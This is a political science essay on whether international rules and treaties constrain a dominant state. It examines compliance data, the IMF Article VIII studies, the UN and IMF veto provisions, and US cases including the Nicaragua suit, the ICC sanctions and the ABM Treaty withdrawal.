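Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, described how he and two colleagues tried to test the link between depth and enforcement in fifty multilateral environmental agreements. All fifty were in force, appeared in a United Nations register, and had the United States as a signatory. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, and ten specified a sanction, a procedure for imposing one, fines, or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.74.

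The association is strong, but the coding makes it hard to interpret. Downs scored depth as the change in members' behavior between the signing of an agreement and the most recent published accounts of its effects. This counts any improvement after signing as depth, even if it would have happened anyway, which is the mistake the 1996 article warned against. The causation could also run the other way, since strong penalties may have caused the larger changes in behavior. Downs calls the depth measure "admittedly crude" and wants readers to treat the data with skepticism.

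The simple count may be more useful for the question of self-binding. Seven in ten of the environmental agreements that the United States had signed carried no binding penalty. If deep agreements usually need penalties, probably few of these were deep. The count does not prove that they were shallow, because states can punish one another in ways that no treaty mentions, such as by holding up an unrelated negotiation. Rare punishment does not prove it either, since a threat that works never has to be carried out.

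### What ten rules reveal about a leader

Suppose a leading state has accepted ten rules. It keeps the eight that forbid nothing it wants and breaks the two that block something it badly wants. Its compliance rate is 80 percent, which seems good, even though it broke every rule that conflicted with what it wanted.

An outside government that starts from even odds, as in the earlier example, can use Bayes' rule to judge whether this leader is restrained or aggressive:

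P(restrained | behavior) = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·a),

where p is the probability it began with, r is the chance that a restrained leader would have behaved this way, and a is the chance that an aggressive one would have.

Keeping eight easy rules leaves the estimate at 50 percent, because r and a are both 1 for easy rules. Keeping one hard rule would raise it to 80 percent if, as assumed earlier, r is 0.8 and a is 0.2.

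The leader in the example broke both hard rules. If the two cases are independent, a restrained leader would do that with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and an aggressive one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The outside government should now put the chance that the leader is restrained at about 6 percent. A second leader might keep both hard rules and break two easy ones through clerical errors, such as filing reports late, that either type is equally likely to make. This leader's compliance rate is also 80 percent, but the chance that the leader is restrained is about 94 percent.

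Few real rules are perfectly easy to keep, so a long record of compliance carries some information. If a restrained leader would keep an easy rule 99 times in 100 and an aggressive leader 97 times, eight cases of compliance raise the estimated probability that a leader is restrained from 50 to about 54 percent. It would take 68 such cases to provide as much evidence as one hard case.

These results depend on the assumed probabilities, especially how likely an aggressive leader is to keep the rule in the hard case. If fear of losing its allies would make even an aggressive leader keep the rule six times out of ten, keeping it raises the estimate only to 57 percent. The restraint is still costly, but others learn more from it about the strength of the penalty than about the leader's character, and they have less reason for confidence if the penalty later weakens. Others can also learn from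 a promise when a leader makes it, before any test arrives, and signaling models cover that case.

### Do treaties constrain or only screen?

A dispute related to the depth of a treaty's rules is about which states join it. A treaty constrains if joining it changes what a state later does, and it screens if it only attracts states that would have behaved the same way anyway. Researchers have debated this in most detail for Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement.

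A country that accepts the IMF's Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, so that importers and borrowers can always get the foreign currency to pay their bills. Members can delay accepting it indefinitely, but they cannot withdraw afterward. The promise becomes inconvenient when a country runs short of reserves, and the IMF rarely punishes countries that break it.

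Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly data on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 to estimate how a commitment to keep payments open affected the probability that a country would restrict them. The model controlled for economic conditions, such as growth, reserves and swings in the terms of trade, and for how long the country had gone without restrictions. For two otherwise similar countries, the probability was 87 percent without the commitment and 69 percent with it, a gap of 18 points. The gap was about 27 points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions and had almost disappeared after six. Simmons argues that governments that have staked their reputation on openness fear losing the confidence of investors and traders.

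Simmons did not correct for the possibility that the countries accepting Article VIII were already committed to its terms. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) addressed this problem with the same data. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of country-years and non-signatories in 76 percent, but much of that difference existed before anyone signed. Over roughly the last four years before signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, by which point their behavior was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. This is consistent with IMF practice, since the Fund generally encourages members to accept Article VIII only after they have removed most of their restrictions.

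Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, do not appear in any dataset. To allow for them, von Stein estimated the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together and let their unexplained parts correlate. If countries that were unlikely to sign but did so also restricted payments less than their circumstances would predict, some unmeasured factor probably influenced both decisions. Among signatories the correlation was clear, at −0.53. With this correction, the commitment made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions. From the second year on, the effect was close to zero, compared with 23 points in the uncorrected model.

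She interprets Article VIII as mainly a screening device. Becoming a signatory takes enough effort to deter governments that do not mean to comply, so signature still gives markets useful information. But if the conditions that led a state to sign change, she concludes, the legal commitment appears to have little power to keep it compliant. The critics of self-binding make much the same argument about the United States.

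Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that takes a commitment seriously enough to join may later face a temptation it did not foresee, and concern for its reputation may then hold it back. They added that a treaty could also cause a government to liberalize before signing, because it would want to be sure it could comply before promising to.

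They also reran von Stein's model with the correlations fixed at zero, which switches off the correction for selection. The effect for countries that had restricted payments in the past year was 13.7 points without the correction and 9.8 with it. Selection thus explained only a small part of the gap between her results and Simmons's. Most of the rest came from other choices, such as how each model allowed for the passage of time. They found too that one of her variables marked the years after signature and so identified signatories almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable.

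Their own method was to match countries that signed with similar countries that had not. They took 66 countries that signed during the period and compared the six years around each signature with 1,634 other six-year windows to find a match. The comparison included signs of a government's will to liberalize, such as GATT membership and openness to foreign capital. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories had a good enough match. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

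That interval is wide enough to include von Stein's 13 points. Matching also assumes that the measured traits capture everything important, as Simmons and Hopkins concede in their reply, and von Stein set out to avoid that assumption. Her strongest evidence is the fall in restrictions before signature, which does not depend on her disputed estimator. But even the smallest effect that Simmons and Hopkins accept is substantial: a country one year past its last restriction has a 24 percent chance of restricting again if it is outside Article VIII and an 11 percent chance if it is inside. The treaty probably does constrain for a time, though how strongly is uncertain.

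A rule's effect also depends on when it is measured. In Simmons's model, five years after its last restriction, a country had about a 6 percent chance of imposing new ones without the commitment and 3.5 percent with it. Few countries at that stage wanted to impose restrictions, so the rule had little to prevent. An average over all years mixes these easy cases with the harder early ones.

### Bargaining over rules that will last

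States also shape their future compliance when they negotiate. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) criticized earlier theorists for treating each issue as a problem of either agreeing on terms or preventing cheating. He argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation involves both, because there are always many ways to write a treaty and governments disagree about which is best. His model has two linked phases, in which states first bargain over the deal and then have to enforce it.

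If states expect to deal with one another for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce because the threat of future retaliation deters cheating. But the same expectation can make bargaining harder, because favorable terms are worth more when a state will live with them for years. Each side therefore has more reason to hold out for a better deal, and agreement may come late or not at all.

This affects how to read the record of a leading state that, like Ikenberry's, wants its rules to outlast its dominance. The more durable it expects the rules to be, the harder it should press for terms that suit it, and the fewer burdensome obligations the final text is likely to place on it. Weaker states have the same incentive but less bargaining power. Governments can also bargain over the penalties. Downs suggests that the GATT's were weak on purpose, because politicians wanted them high enough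 to discourage frequent cheating but low enough to accept in a severe recession, when protecting an industry might be worth it. A state that breaks a rule and accepts such a penalty may be doing what the drafters expected.

Powerful states can also get out of a burdensome rule without breaking it. Fearon distinguishes bargaining over new benefits from attempts to renegotiate an existing arrangement, in which one party threatens to stop cooperating unless the others change the terms. His most striking examples are threatened trade wars among rich countries, in which the United States typically wants the new terms. If the threat works, no breach appears in the record, so the compliance rate does not change.

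### Studying a single hegemon

Simmons lists the United States among 38 countries with a perfect record under Article VIII as of 1997. Compliance probably cost the country little. Foreigners accept dollars, so the American government seldom had to ration foreign currency to pay for imports. Its harder monetary promise was to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. Her data do not cover that promise, which Washington abandoned in 1971.

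Statistical methods cannot settle whether a hegemon would have acted differently without its rules. Matching compares each signatory with a similar country that did not join, but nearly a third of ordinary signatories had no such counterpart, and a hegemon has none. The average effect across 133 countries is also a poor guide to a hegemon's behavior, because Simmons attributes much of that effect to competition among countries for investors' trust, which may matter less to the issuer of the world's main currency than to most countries.

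Historians can still estimate a rule's depth case by case. The SALT evidence suggests comparing what the government planned before it accepted the rule with the final text. This requires internal documents or published programs, and it works best for things that governments plan in numbers, such as missiles or tariffs.

Another approach is to look at temptations that arise after a state has committed itself to a rule, since it cannot have chosen the rule with them in mind. Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, studied one such case. After the International Criminal Court was created, the United States pressed both members and non-members to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to it. Some signed under this pressure, which included threats of military sanctions, but Kelley found that power and threats only partly explained which countries signed. Refusals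 by members of the court are the kind of hard case that the critique calls for, though they test the restraint of weaker states rather than that of the hegemon.

Downs and his colleagues offer another reason to concentrate on hard cases. They expect violations to be a less distorted sample than treaties, because governments have little reason to break an agreement that doesn't burden them. Recorded violations should therefore come disproportionately from rules that did impose a burden. Near-violations, in which a government seriously considered breaking a rule but kept it, are informative for the same reason.

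Hard cases may be rare. Chayes and Chayes cite a manuscript in which the political scientist Robert Keohane surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases of inconvenient commitments, in which there was a serious question of whether to comply. They also cite a count of 10,189 treaties and other international agreements that the United States made between 1789 and 1979. Dividing one figure by the other would not give a rate, because one agreement can produce many hard cases and Keohane counted only those he found theoretically interesting. Still, forty is so small next to 10,189 that nearly all of the American record probably consists of easy cases.

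With so few hard cases, the result depends heavily on how a researcher identifies them. Evidence that a rule was costly must come from something other than the state's decision to keep or break it, for example advisers' memoranda or the sums at stake. If a researcher assumes that a rule was easy to keep because the state kept it, no case can disprove the critique.

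## How postwar institutions limited the cost to the United States

A researcher looking for hard cases can start with the text of a rule. Negotiators who expect a rule to sometimes hurt a powerful member often add a veto, a loose definition or a right to leave. The agreements the United States joined after 1945 contain many such provisions. They made its commitments less burdensome, but most were also available to other members, and one led the United States to lose a lawsuit.

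### Votes that the United States could block

Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced on the United Nations' *Voting System* page, requires nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes for any decision that is not procedural, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Those members are China, France, Russia (in the Soviet Union's old seat), the United Kingdom and the United States, and any one of them can defeat a resolution by voting against it. Only the Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and the veto lets the United States block any such order against itself.

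The article's one exception is that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council considers how to settle it peacefully under Chapter VI of the Charter. It need not abstain on sanctions or military force, which come under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures aimed at itself. Doing so causes it some embarrassment but has no other consequence. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain and let it pass.

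In the Security Council's first two decades, the United States could usually find a majority, and the veto mostly got in its way. In 1946 it even proposed suspending the veto for violations of atomic energy controls. The United States cast its first veto in 1970, by which time the Soviet Union had cast about a hundred. This early record does not fit the idea of the veto as an American privilege, though the veto did protect the United States in case it lost its majority.

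The United States has enough votes at the International Monetary Fund to block major decisions. Members vote in proportion to their quotas, which are their core financial contributions. *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, puts the American share at 16.49 percent. That leaves the other 190 members with 83.51 percent, short of the 85 percent that major decisions need. According to a list published by the IMF (2016), these decisions include changes in quotas, sales of gold, amendments to the founding agreement and the expulsion of a member. The others therefore cannot dilute the American vote, rewrite the rules or expel the United States unless it agrees.

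The American veto has a margin of only 1.5 percentage points. The founding agreement, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required a "four-fifths majority" to change quotas, so a member needed more than 20 percent of the votes to block a change, more than the United States has today. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), the United States let its share decline, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment, while it protected its veto. Raising the required majority made this possible. According to a Boston University study of IMF quotas (2025), the American share would drop to 13.99 percent if the Fund redistributed all quotas strictly by its own formula. The United States can block such a redistribution, which would end its veto.

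The 85 percent threshold helps the United States block changes it opposes but makes it harder to pass changes it wants. European members can also block proposals when they act together, because they hold more than 15 percent of the votes between them. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research by Leech, who found that American voting power is much greater than the country's share of votes but falls steeply as the required majority rises. Voting power here means the chance that a member's vote decides the outcome. If every decision needed unanimity, the United States could block anything, but so could the smallest member, and the two would be equally able to get a proposal passed.

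Congress has used this power mainly by not acting. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to a reform that raised the shares of China, Brazil and India, largely by reducing Europe's. The reform needed the acceptance of members with 85 percent of the votes, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015. In 2023 the members agreed to raise quotas by 50 percent, but Reuters reported in April 2026 that Congress had still not approved the increase (Lawder and Shalal 2026). The 2023 deal preserves the American veto, requires no budget outlay and has had the support of Treasury secretaries from both parties.

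Such delays eventually have disadvantages for the United States. China's share of the world economy grew from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, but its voting shares at the IMF and the World Bank lagged far behind. The Congressional Research Service reports that many observers see this as one reason China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 without the United States. China has 26.4 percent of the votes there, and the bank's most important decisions require 75 percent, so China has a veto like the one the United States has at the IMF.

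### Obligations that each state interprets for itself

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the organization from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". It was meant to keep the UN out of affairs such as racial segregation in the American South. The League of Nations had used narrower wording, covering only matters that were "solely" domestic under international law. Any member can invoke Article 2(7) without a formal penalty. The protection is incomplete, since it does not apply to Chapter VII enforcement and the Charter does not specify who decides what is domestic. South Africa invoked it for years to stop the General Assembly from discussing apartheid, but the discussions went ahead.

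Senator Tom Connally closed that second gap for the United States in one important setting. In 1946 the country accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so other states that had done the same could sue it without first asking its consent. The Senate committee's draft excluded disputes over domestic matters. The legal scholar Henkin (1971) pointed out in *The Connally Reservation Revisited and, Hopefully, Contained* that this exclusion would have changed nothing, because the Court would have decided which matters were domestic. Connally's amendment gave that decision to the United States by adding the words "as determined by the United States of America".

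The United States relied on those words when Switzerland sued over a Swiss company's claim to shares that the United States had seized in wartime as enemy property. Lauterpacht (1959), the British judge on the Court, records in his dissenting opinion in *Interhandel* that the American lawyers invoked the reservation to cover the sale of the shares. The Court dismissed the Swiss claim on another ground, without having to rule on whether a state could be the judge in its own case.

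The reservation worked against the United States when it was the one suing. In July 1955 Bulgarian fighters shot down an Israeli airliner, and nine Americans were among the dead, according to an American letter in the International Court of Justice's *Correspondence* on the case. The United States sued Bulgaria in 1957. Compulsory jurisdiction is reciprocal, so a state can be held only to what both sides have accepted. Bulgaria could therefore invoke the American reservation and decide for itself that the incident was a domestic matter.

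American lawyers first argued that the Court could reject a determination made arbitrarily and in bad faith. Henkin recounts that they later withdrew this argument and conceded that the Court was bound "irrespective of the propriety or arbitrariness of the determination". The concession left the United States with little to argue, and in May 1960, before the hearings opened, it dropped its case. The summary in the International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 27 July 1955 (United States of America v. Bulgaria)* gives only "further consideration" as the reason.

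Henkin argues that the reservation let the United States keep the last word on whether a dispute was truly domestic, but did not give it a right to refuse any lawsuit it disliked. Connally told the Senate that he did not believe his government would use "a subterfuge, a pretext, or a pretense" to block a judgment. He may well have meant this, but the Court could not review the determination, so only American good faith kept the reservation narrow, and foreign governments had no way to enforce that. The reservation also did not cover cases that came to the Court by another route, such as a treaty that named it as the forum for disputes, which is how part of Nicaragua's suit in the 1980s survived.

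NATO's central promise also leaves room for judgment. Article 5 of the *North Atlantic Treaty* treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all, but commits each ally only to "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". This spared the United States an automatic commitment to go to war. Article 11 has members carry out the treaty through their own constitutional processes, which preserves Congress's power to declare war. Article 6 limits the promise to attacks in Europe, North America and the Atlantic area north of the Tropic of Cancer, so Washington did not have to defend most of its allies' colonies. *NATO's Response to Aggression*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that the allies must first agree that an armed attack has taken place.

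Every ally has this freedom, and an ally that sent only medical supplies could claim to have met the letter of Article 5. But doing so would weaken deterrence, because the promise deters an attacker only if the attacker expects real help to arrive. A leading state would lose more. American guarantees in Asia would lose credibility along with the one in Europe, and Washington would lose influence over its allies, much of which came from their dependence on its protection. American troops stationed in Germany would also have been in the fighting from the first day, so their presence may have committed the United States more firmly than the treaty's words did.

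### The right to leave

A treaty with a withdrawal clause binds a state only for the notice period, even if the treaty has no end date. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles, was to be "of unlimited duration". But Article XV let either side withdraw if it decided for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The withdrawing state had only to give six months' notice and state its reasons, as President George W. Bush did in December 2001.

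The clause let a party leave if new weapons or a new enemy made the limits dangerous, so that it did not have to choose between its security and breaking the treaty. It was as useful to Moscow as to Washington. The North Atlantic Treaty has a simpler version in Article 13. Since 1969, twenty years after the treaty took effect, any member has been able to leave on a year's notice without giving a reason.

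A government that receives six months' notice of a withdrawal can use the time to negotiate, build weapons or look for allies. But it cannot stop the withdrawal, and six months is short compared with the years a missile program takes. Lawful withdrawal also does not lower a state's compliance rate, because a state that gives proper notice breaks no rule by leaving.

### Informal control in emergencies

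The 85 percent rule does not give the United States a veto over the IMF's ordinary business. Approving a loan takes only half the votes, so other members could lend to a country over American objections or turn down one that Washington wanted to help. But the Congressional Research Service cites several studies that suggest the United States has considerable informal influence, including evidence that American allies tend to get better terms from the Fund. The Fund has its headquarters in Washington, and by custom an American holds its second-highest post.

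The political scientist Randall Stone offers a theory to explain this pattern in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), which asks how the United States can control the Fund with only about 17 percent of the votes. In his account, formal rules govern ordinary times and give weaker members more say than their power alone would earn them. When the leading state's important interests are at stake, informal practices let it take over. Weaker states accept this because the leader could otherwise act on its own, and an institution that the leader ignored would be of little use to them. The leader has reason to intervene sparingly, because the other states would stop entrusting decisions to the institution if the leader overrode the rules whenever it liked.

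Stone tests his argument mainly on IMF lending. He combines program data with archival documents and interviews, and finds that American interests affected the size of loans, their conditions and how strictly the Fund enforced them. He examines the shortcomings of the programs in Mexico, Russia, South Korea, Indonesia and Argentina. He also compares the Fund with the World Trade Organization and the European Union, and argues that the differences among them reflect how power and interests are distributed among their members.

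The lending evidence supports the claim of influence better than the claim of a bargain. A country in a financial crisis goes to the Fund because few others will lend to it. It may tolerate American interference for the same reason, rather than because it values formal rules in quieter years. In addition, even a Fund free of American influence might be generous to the countries Washington cares about most, because they are often large economies whose collapse would hurt their neighbors.

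If Stone is right, the leading state will follow the formal rules most of the time and set them aside when the stakes are high, so a good record in ordinary years does not show how it will behave in an emergency. This is almost exactly the weak version of the critique. But the strong version, that rules never bind a hegemon, does not fit his account of ordinary times. A leader that lets the Fund turn down a minor ally so that it can still rescue a major one later has given up something it wanted.

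### What the escape clauses bought

An obvious defense of these provisions is that the United States would not have joined without them. Treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which had refused to let the country join the League of Nations, partly over an obligation to defend other members' territory. In 1945 the Senate approved the UN Charter, which gave the United States a veto, by 89 votes to 2. The wording of the European alliances also supports this defense. In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Brussels Treaty, which promised a member under attack "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". A year later the North Atlantic Treaty, which included the United States, required each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary". The Europeans were probably right to accept a vaguer promise from a far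 stronger ally, since a strict treaty without the United States would not have restrained it at all.

The same defense applies to the Soviet Union. Moscow would hardly have joined a body in which an American-led majority could order sanctions against it. The veto protected the United States from Council action, but it also kept the United States from using the Council against its main rival. This often limited American power in the Council's first decades.

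An escape clause can also keep a rule from collapsing. In the earlier example, cooperation with weaker states was worth 90 units to the leader, so it would keep a rule if breaking it brought in 60 units but break it for 150. Suppose a chance to gain 150 units comes once in a generation. Without an escape clause, the leader breaks the rule and cooperation ends for good. An escape clause lets it suspend the rule for a time, accept a penalty and then return to the rule.

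An escape clause needs a penalty of the right size. With no penalty, the leader will use the clause even for a gain of 60 units, and the rule will restrain nothing. If the penalty exceeds 90, the leader will do better to break the rule outright. A penalty of 75 would keep the rule in force in ordinary cases and preserve cooperation after the extraordinary one. By this standard, most of the postwar exits look too easy. A veto takes one vote, and withdrawing from the ABM Treaty required six months' written notice. Even a clause with the right penalty would not help the weaker states during the extraordinary case itself, when they most need the rule.

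Easy lawful exits also make it harder to judge from a leading state's record whether it has restrained itself. In hard cases the state can use a veto, reservation or withdrawal, so few of these cases show up as violations. Where exits are scarcer, it must either comply or commit a breach, so a clean record is better evidence of restraint. Until December 2019 the World Trade Organization came closer to this than the GATT had, because a losing member could not block a ruling against it. Then its appeals body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments, and a losing member can now keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The organization also inherited the GATT's security exception, which lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. In 2019 a panel hearing a dispute between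 Ukraine and Russia decided that judges may review how a member uses this exception.

Outsiders can also learn from an exit that a leading state doesn't use. If the state badly wants something and could get it lawfully and without loss, but holds back, fear of a penalty for breaking the rule cannot be the reason. Outsiders then learn more about its character than they would if it complied under threat, provided they can show the temptation was real.

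Development banks offer a current example of a rule that the United States has few ways to escape. It has the largest vote at the World Bank and ties with Japan for the largest at the Asian Development Bank, but it cannot veto individual loans at either. Since 2021, American law has directed the country's representatives at the World Bank's main lending arm to press for an end to China's eligibility to borrow. Under a 2018 agreement among the Bank's members, however, the borrower makes the final decision, and China has shown no sign of wanting to stop. The Congressional Research Service counts more than $17 billion in financing from the two banks to China between 2020 and 2025. The United States has stayed in both banks even though they lend to its chief rival against its wishes. But the sums are modest, and annual lending fell from $4.3 billion to $2 billion over the period, so the rule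 may be hurting American interests less each year.

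## What the United States did when rules and major interests collided

A government with vetoes, reservations and exit clauses seldom has to break a rule outright, so the most useful cases are those in which such provisions were missing, worked too slowly or did not go far enough. It helps to sort these cases by whether the rule blocked something the government wanted at the time and by how much was at stake, based on evidence other than what the government then did.

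The first question excludes most of the American record. Some of the remaining cases involve modest stakes, as when Washington changed a tariff or a regulation after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. In a few, a rule conflicted with something the government considered important. Two well-known examples are Nixon's decision in 1971 to stop exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold and George W. Bush's invasion of Iraq in 2003 without explicit Security Council approval. Three others need a longer account because we can trace what the United States lost in each.

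### Nicaragua

In early 1984 the CIA laid mines in Nicaraguan harbors as part of a campaign against the left-wing Sandinista government, which Washington accused of arming rebels in El Salvador. Nicaragua prepared to sue at the International Court of Justice. The United States had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946 and promised six months' notice before ending that acceptance. On April 6, three days before Nicaragua filed its suit, Secretary of State George Shultz informed the United Nations that the acceptance no longer covered Central American disputes. The change was to take effect at once and last two years.

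State Department officials acknowledged that the United States had never before acted to block a specific dispute, according to a news report from that month in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. Robert Owen, the department's top lawyer at the end of the Carter administration, predicted that others would treat the move as an admission that the mining was illegal.

The Court did not accept the change. A promise of notice is useless if a government can drop it on learning that a suit is coming. According to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the judges ordered the United States on May 10, 1984 to stop restricting access to Nicaraguan ports, in particular by laying mines. The order required little of Washington, since the Senate had already condemned the mining 84 to 12 and the administration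 said it had ended. On November 26 the Court ruled that it could hear the whole case, and on January 18, 1985 the United States announced it would take no further part.

*Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*, a Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder from the files of John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and now chief justice, contains a December 1984 draft of the American statement. The draft objects that only 43 of the UN's 159 members accepted compulsory jurisdiction, that 11 of the 16 judges came from countries that did not, and that the United States could not show secret intelligence to a court with two judges from the Soviet bloc. Some of this had substance. Five judges dissented on whether Nicaragua had ever validly accepted the Court's jurisdiction. But the draft also maintains that the United States "never conceived of such a role" for the Court when it accepted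 jurisdiction in 1946. If that is true, the United States never meant its acceptance to cover a case this important.

In its June 27, 1986, judgment on the merits, the Court rejected the American claim of collective self-defense, found that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua, and ordered it to stop and pay reparations. On October 18 Reagan signed a law providing new aid to the Nicaraguan rebels, as the American delegate told the UN Security Council a few days later. On October 28 the United States vetoed a draft resolution that called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*. The vote was 11 to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to United Nations records. The Court never set the amount of reparations. Nicaraguan voters replaced the Sandinista government in 1990, and the new government dropped the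 case the next year.

The United States damaged its reputation and reduced its access to the Court. In October 1985 it ended its general acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction, by the letter reprinted as *Department of State Letter and Statement concerning Termination of Acceptance* (1985). This time it gave the full six months' notice, when nothing urgent depended on it, but it had broken the same notice rule under pressure eighteen months earlier.

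The stakes are less clear than the government's language suggests. The draft statement refers to "vital national security interests", but Congress cut off money for the rebels in October 1984 and did not restore military aid for two years. If the stakes were only moderate, the case is worse for defenders of binding rules, because the expected penalties were too small to outweigh even a moderate temptation.

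### The International Criminal Court

The United States never joined the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offenses, so its campaign against the court breaks no promise to obey it. They are in conflict because the court can prosecute people of any nationality for crimes committed on a member's territory. Congress's *American Servicemembers Protection Act of 2002* cites testimony by David Scheffer, the chief American negotiator, that American troops abroad could face prosecution under a treaty their country had rejected. Countries adopted the treaty in 1998 by a vote of 120 to 7. President Clinton signed it on December 31, 2000, but advised his successor not to seek ratification until the court met American concerns.

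The American Service-Members' Protection Act of 2002 barred American agencies from cooperating with the International Criminal Court and let the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans and certain allied citizens detained by the court. Human Rights Watch's *US Hague Invasion Act Becomes Law* (2002) reported a strong reaction from allies, particularly the Netherlands, where the court sits. The act also cut military aid to members of the court that would not sign agreements not to surrender Americans to it. NATO members and other major allies were exempt, so the penalty fell mainly on countries that mattered less to Washington.

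Even so, the campaign for Article 98 agreements disrupted American military training in Latin America. By May 2005 a hundred countries had signed, but twelve in Latin America and the Caribbean had not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America* (2007). Those twelve sent 771 officers and officials for American training in 2003, at a cost of about $4.65 million. The next year only Bolivia, which had a temporary waiver, took part. Mexico ratified the International Criminal Court's treaty in October 2005 knowing it could lose aid. At a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2006), a speaker listed Mexico, Brazil and other "key partners" among the countries with which cooperation had declined. Congress lifted the ban on training in October 2006, and Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 7426* dates the repeal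 of the whole military aid ban to January 28, 2008.

The sanctions withheld little money, but that money supported relationships with foreign officers that the Pentagon valued. When governments refused to sign, Washington had to choose between those relationships and its demand. It gave up the sanctions without accepting the International Criminal Court's authority over Americans. It also came to find the court useful against others. In 2005 the United States let the Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur to the court, and in 2022 Congress loosened the 2002 act to allow investigations of foreigners for crimes in Ukraine.

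Relations broke down again when the International Criminal Court threatened Americans and a close ally. In 2020, after its judges authorized an investigation in Afghanistan that could reach American personnel, the first Trump administration sanctioned the prosecutor. President Biden lifted those sanctions in 2021. In November 2024 the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and in February 2025 Trump signed a new sanctions order. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) and Reuters' *US sanctions International Criminal Court president, senior lawyer* (2026) describe sanctions imposed under that order. On October 9, 2026, the State Department sanctioned the court itself, accusing it of illegitimately targeting Americans, as Nerozzi (2026) reports in *US directly sanctions 'rogue' International Criminal Court*. In *The US hits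 the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio promises to "dismantle the ICC, piece by piece", whereas in 2002 the United States had sought an exemption for Americans.

### Leaving the ABM Treaty

For its first decade, the ABM Treaty did little to constrain the United States. A 1974 protocol allowed each side one site with up to 100 interceptors. Congress decided the American site, in North Dakota, was not worth the money and had it shut down almost as soon as it was working.

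The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty became inconvenient after 1983, when Reagan launched a missile defense program based partly in space. In 1985 the administration announced a new interpretation of the treaty that would have permitted far more testing. Senator Sam Nunn and others objected that the Senate had approved the treaty under a narrower interpretation, and Congress refused to fund tests that violated it. The administration insisted that its new interpretation was legally correct but kept its tests within the old limits. This looks like real restraint under moderate temptation, though the technology was immature and Congress imposed much of the restraint.

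On December 13, 2001, George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. His administration wanted defenses against small arsenals such as the one it expected North Korea to build. At first the consequences seemed minor. President Putin called the decision a mistake but signed a new treaty cutting deployed warheads the following May. In June, the day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear delivery systems as an answer to the American exit. How far the withdrawal caused these programs is hard to tell, since Russia had other reasons to modernize. If the withdrawal did cause them, the harm came sixteen years later, long after the responsible officials had left office, which fits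 Glaser's point about governments discounting the future.

### Restraint that may have cost something

The strongest candidate for costly American restraint predates the postwar order. At the Washington conference in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap thirty American capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers central to naval power. Fifteen were old, but the other fifteen were under construction, and the country had already spent some $330 million on them. The resulting treaty followed his plan closely, though it allowed the United States to finish a few ships and convert two hulls into aircraft carriers.

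The United States would probably have had the strongest fleet in the world if it had finished the whole program Congress authorized in 1916. The treaty required deep cuts from that plan, but much smaller cuts from what Congress would have paid for in 1922. The country was coming out of a recession, voters wanted lower taxes, and the Senate had voted unanimously in favor of a naval conference. For the next decade the United States did not even build up to the levels the naval treaties permitted.

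The treaty also barred new fortifications in Guam and the Philippines, which worried the navy because Japan was the likely enemy. That limit lapsed at the end of 1936, but in 1939 the House of Representatives still refused money to improve Guam's harbor. These votes suggest that Congress would not have paid for much more even without a treaty. They can't prove it, because fifteen years under the limits may have weakened the case for a larger navy. If so, that would be an example of Jervis's argument that institutions shape which tools a government later has.

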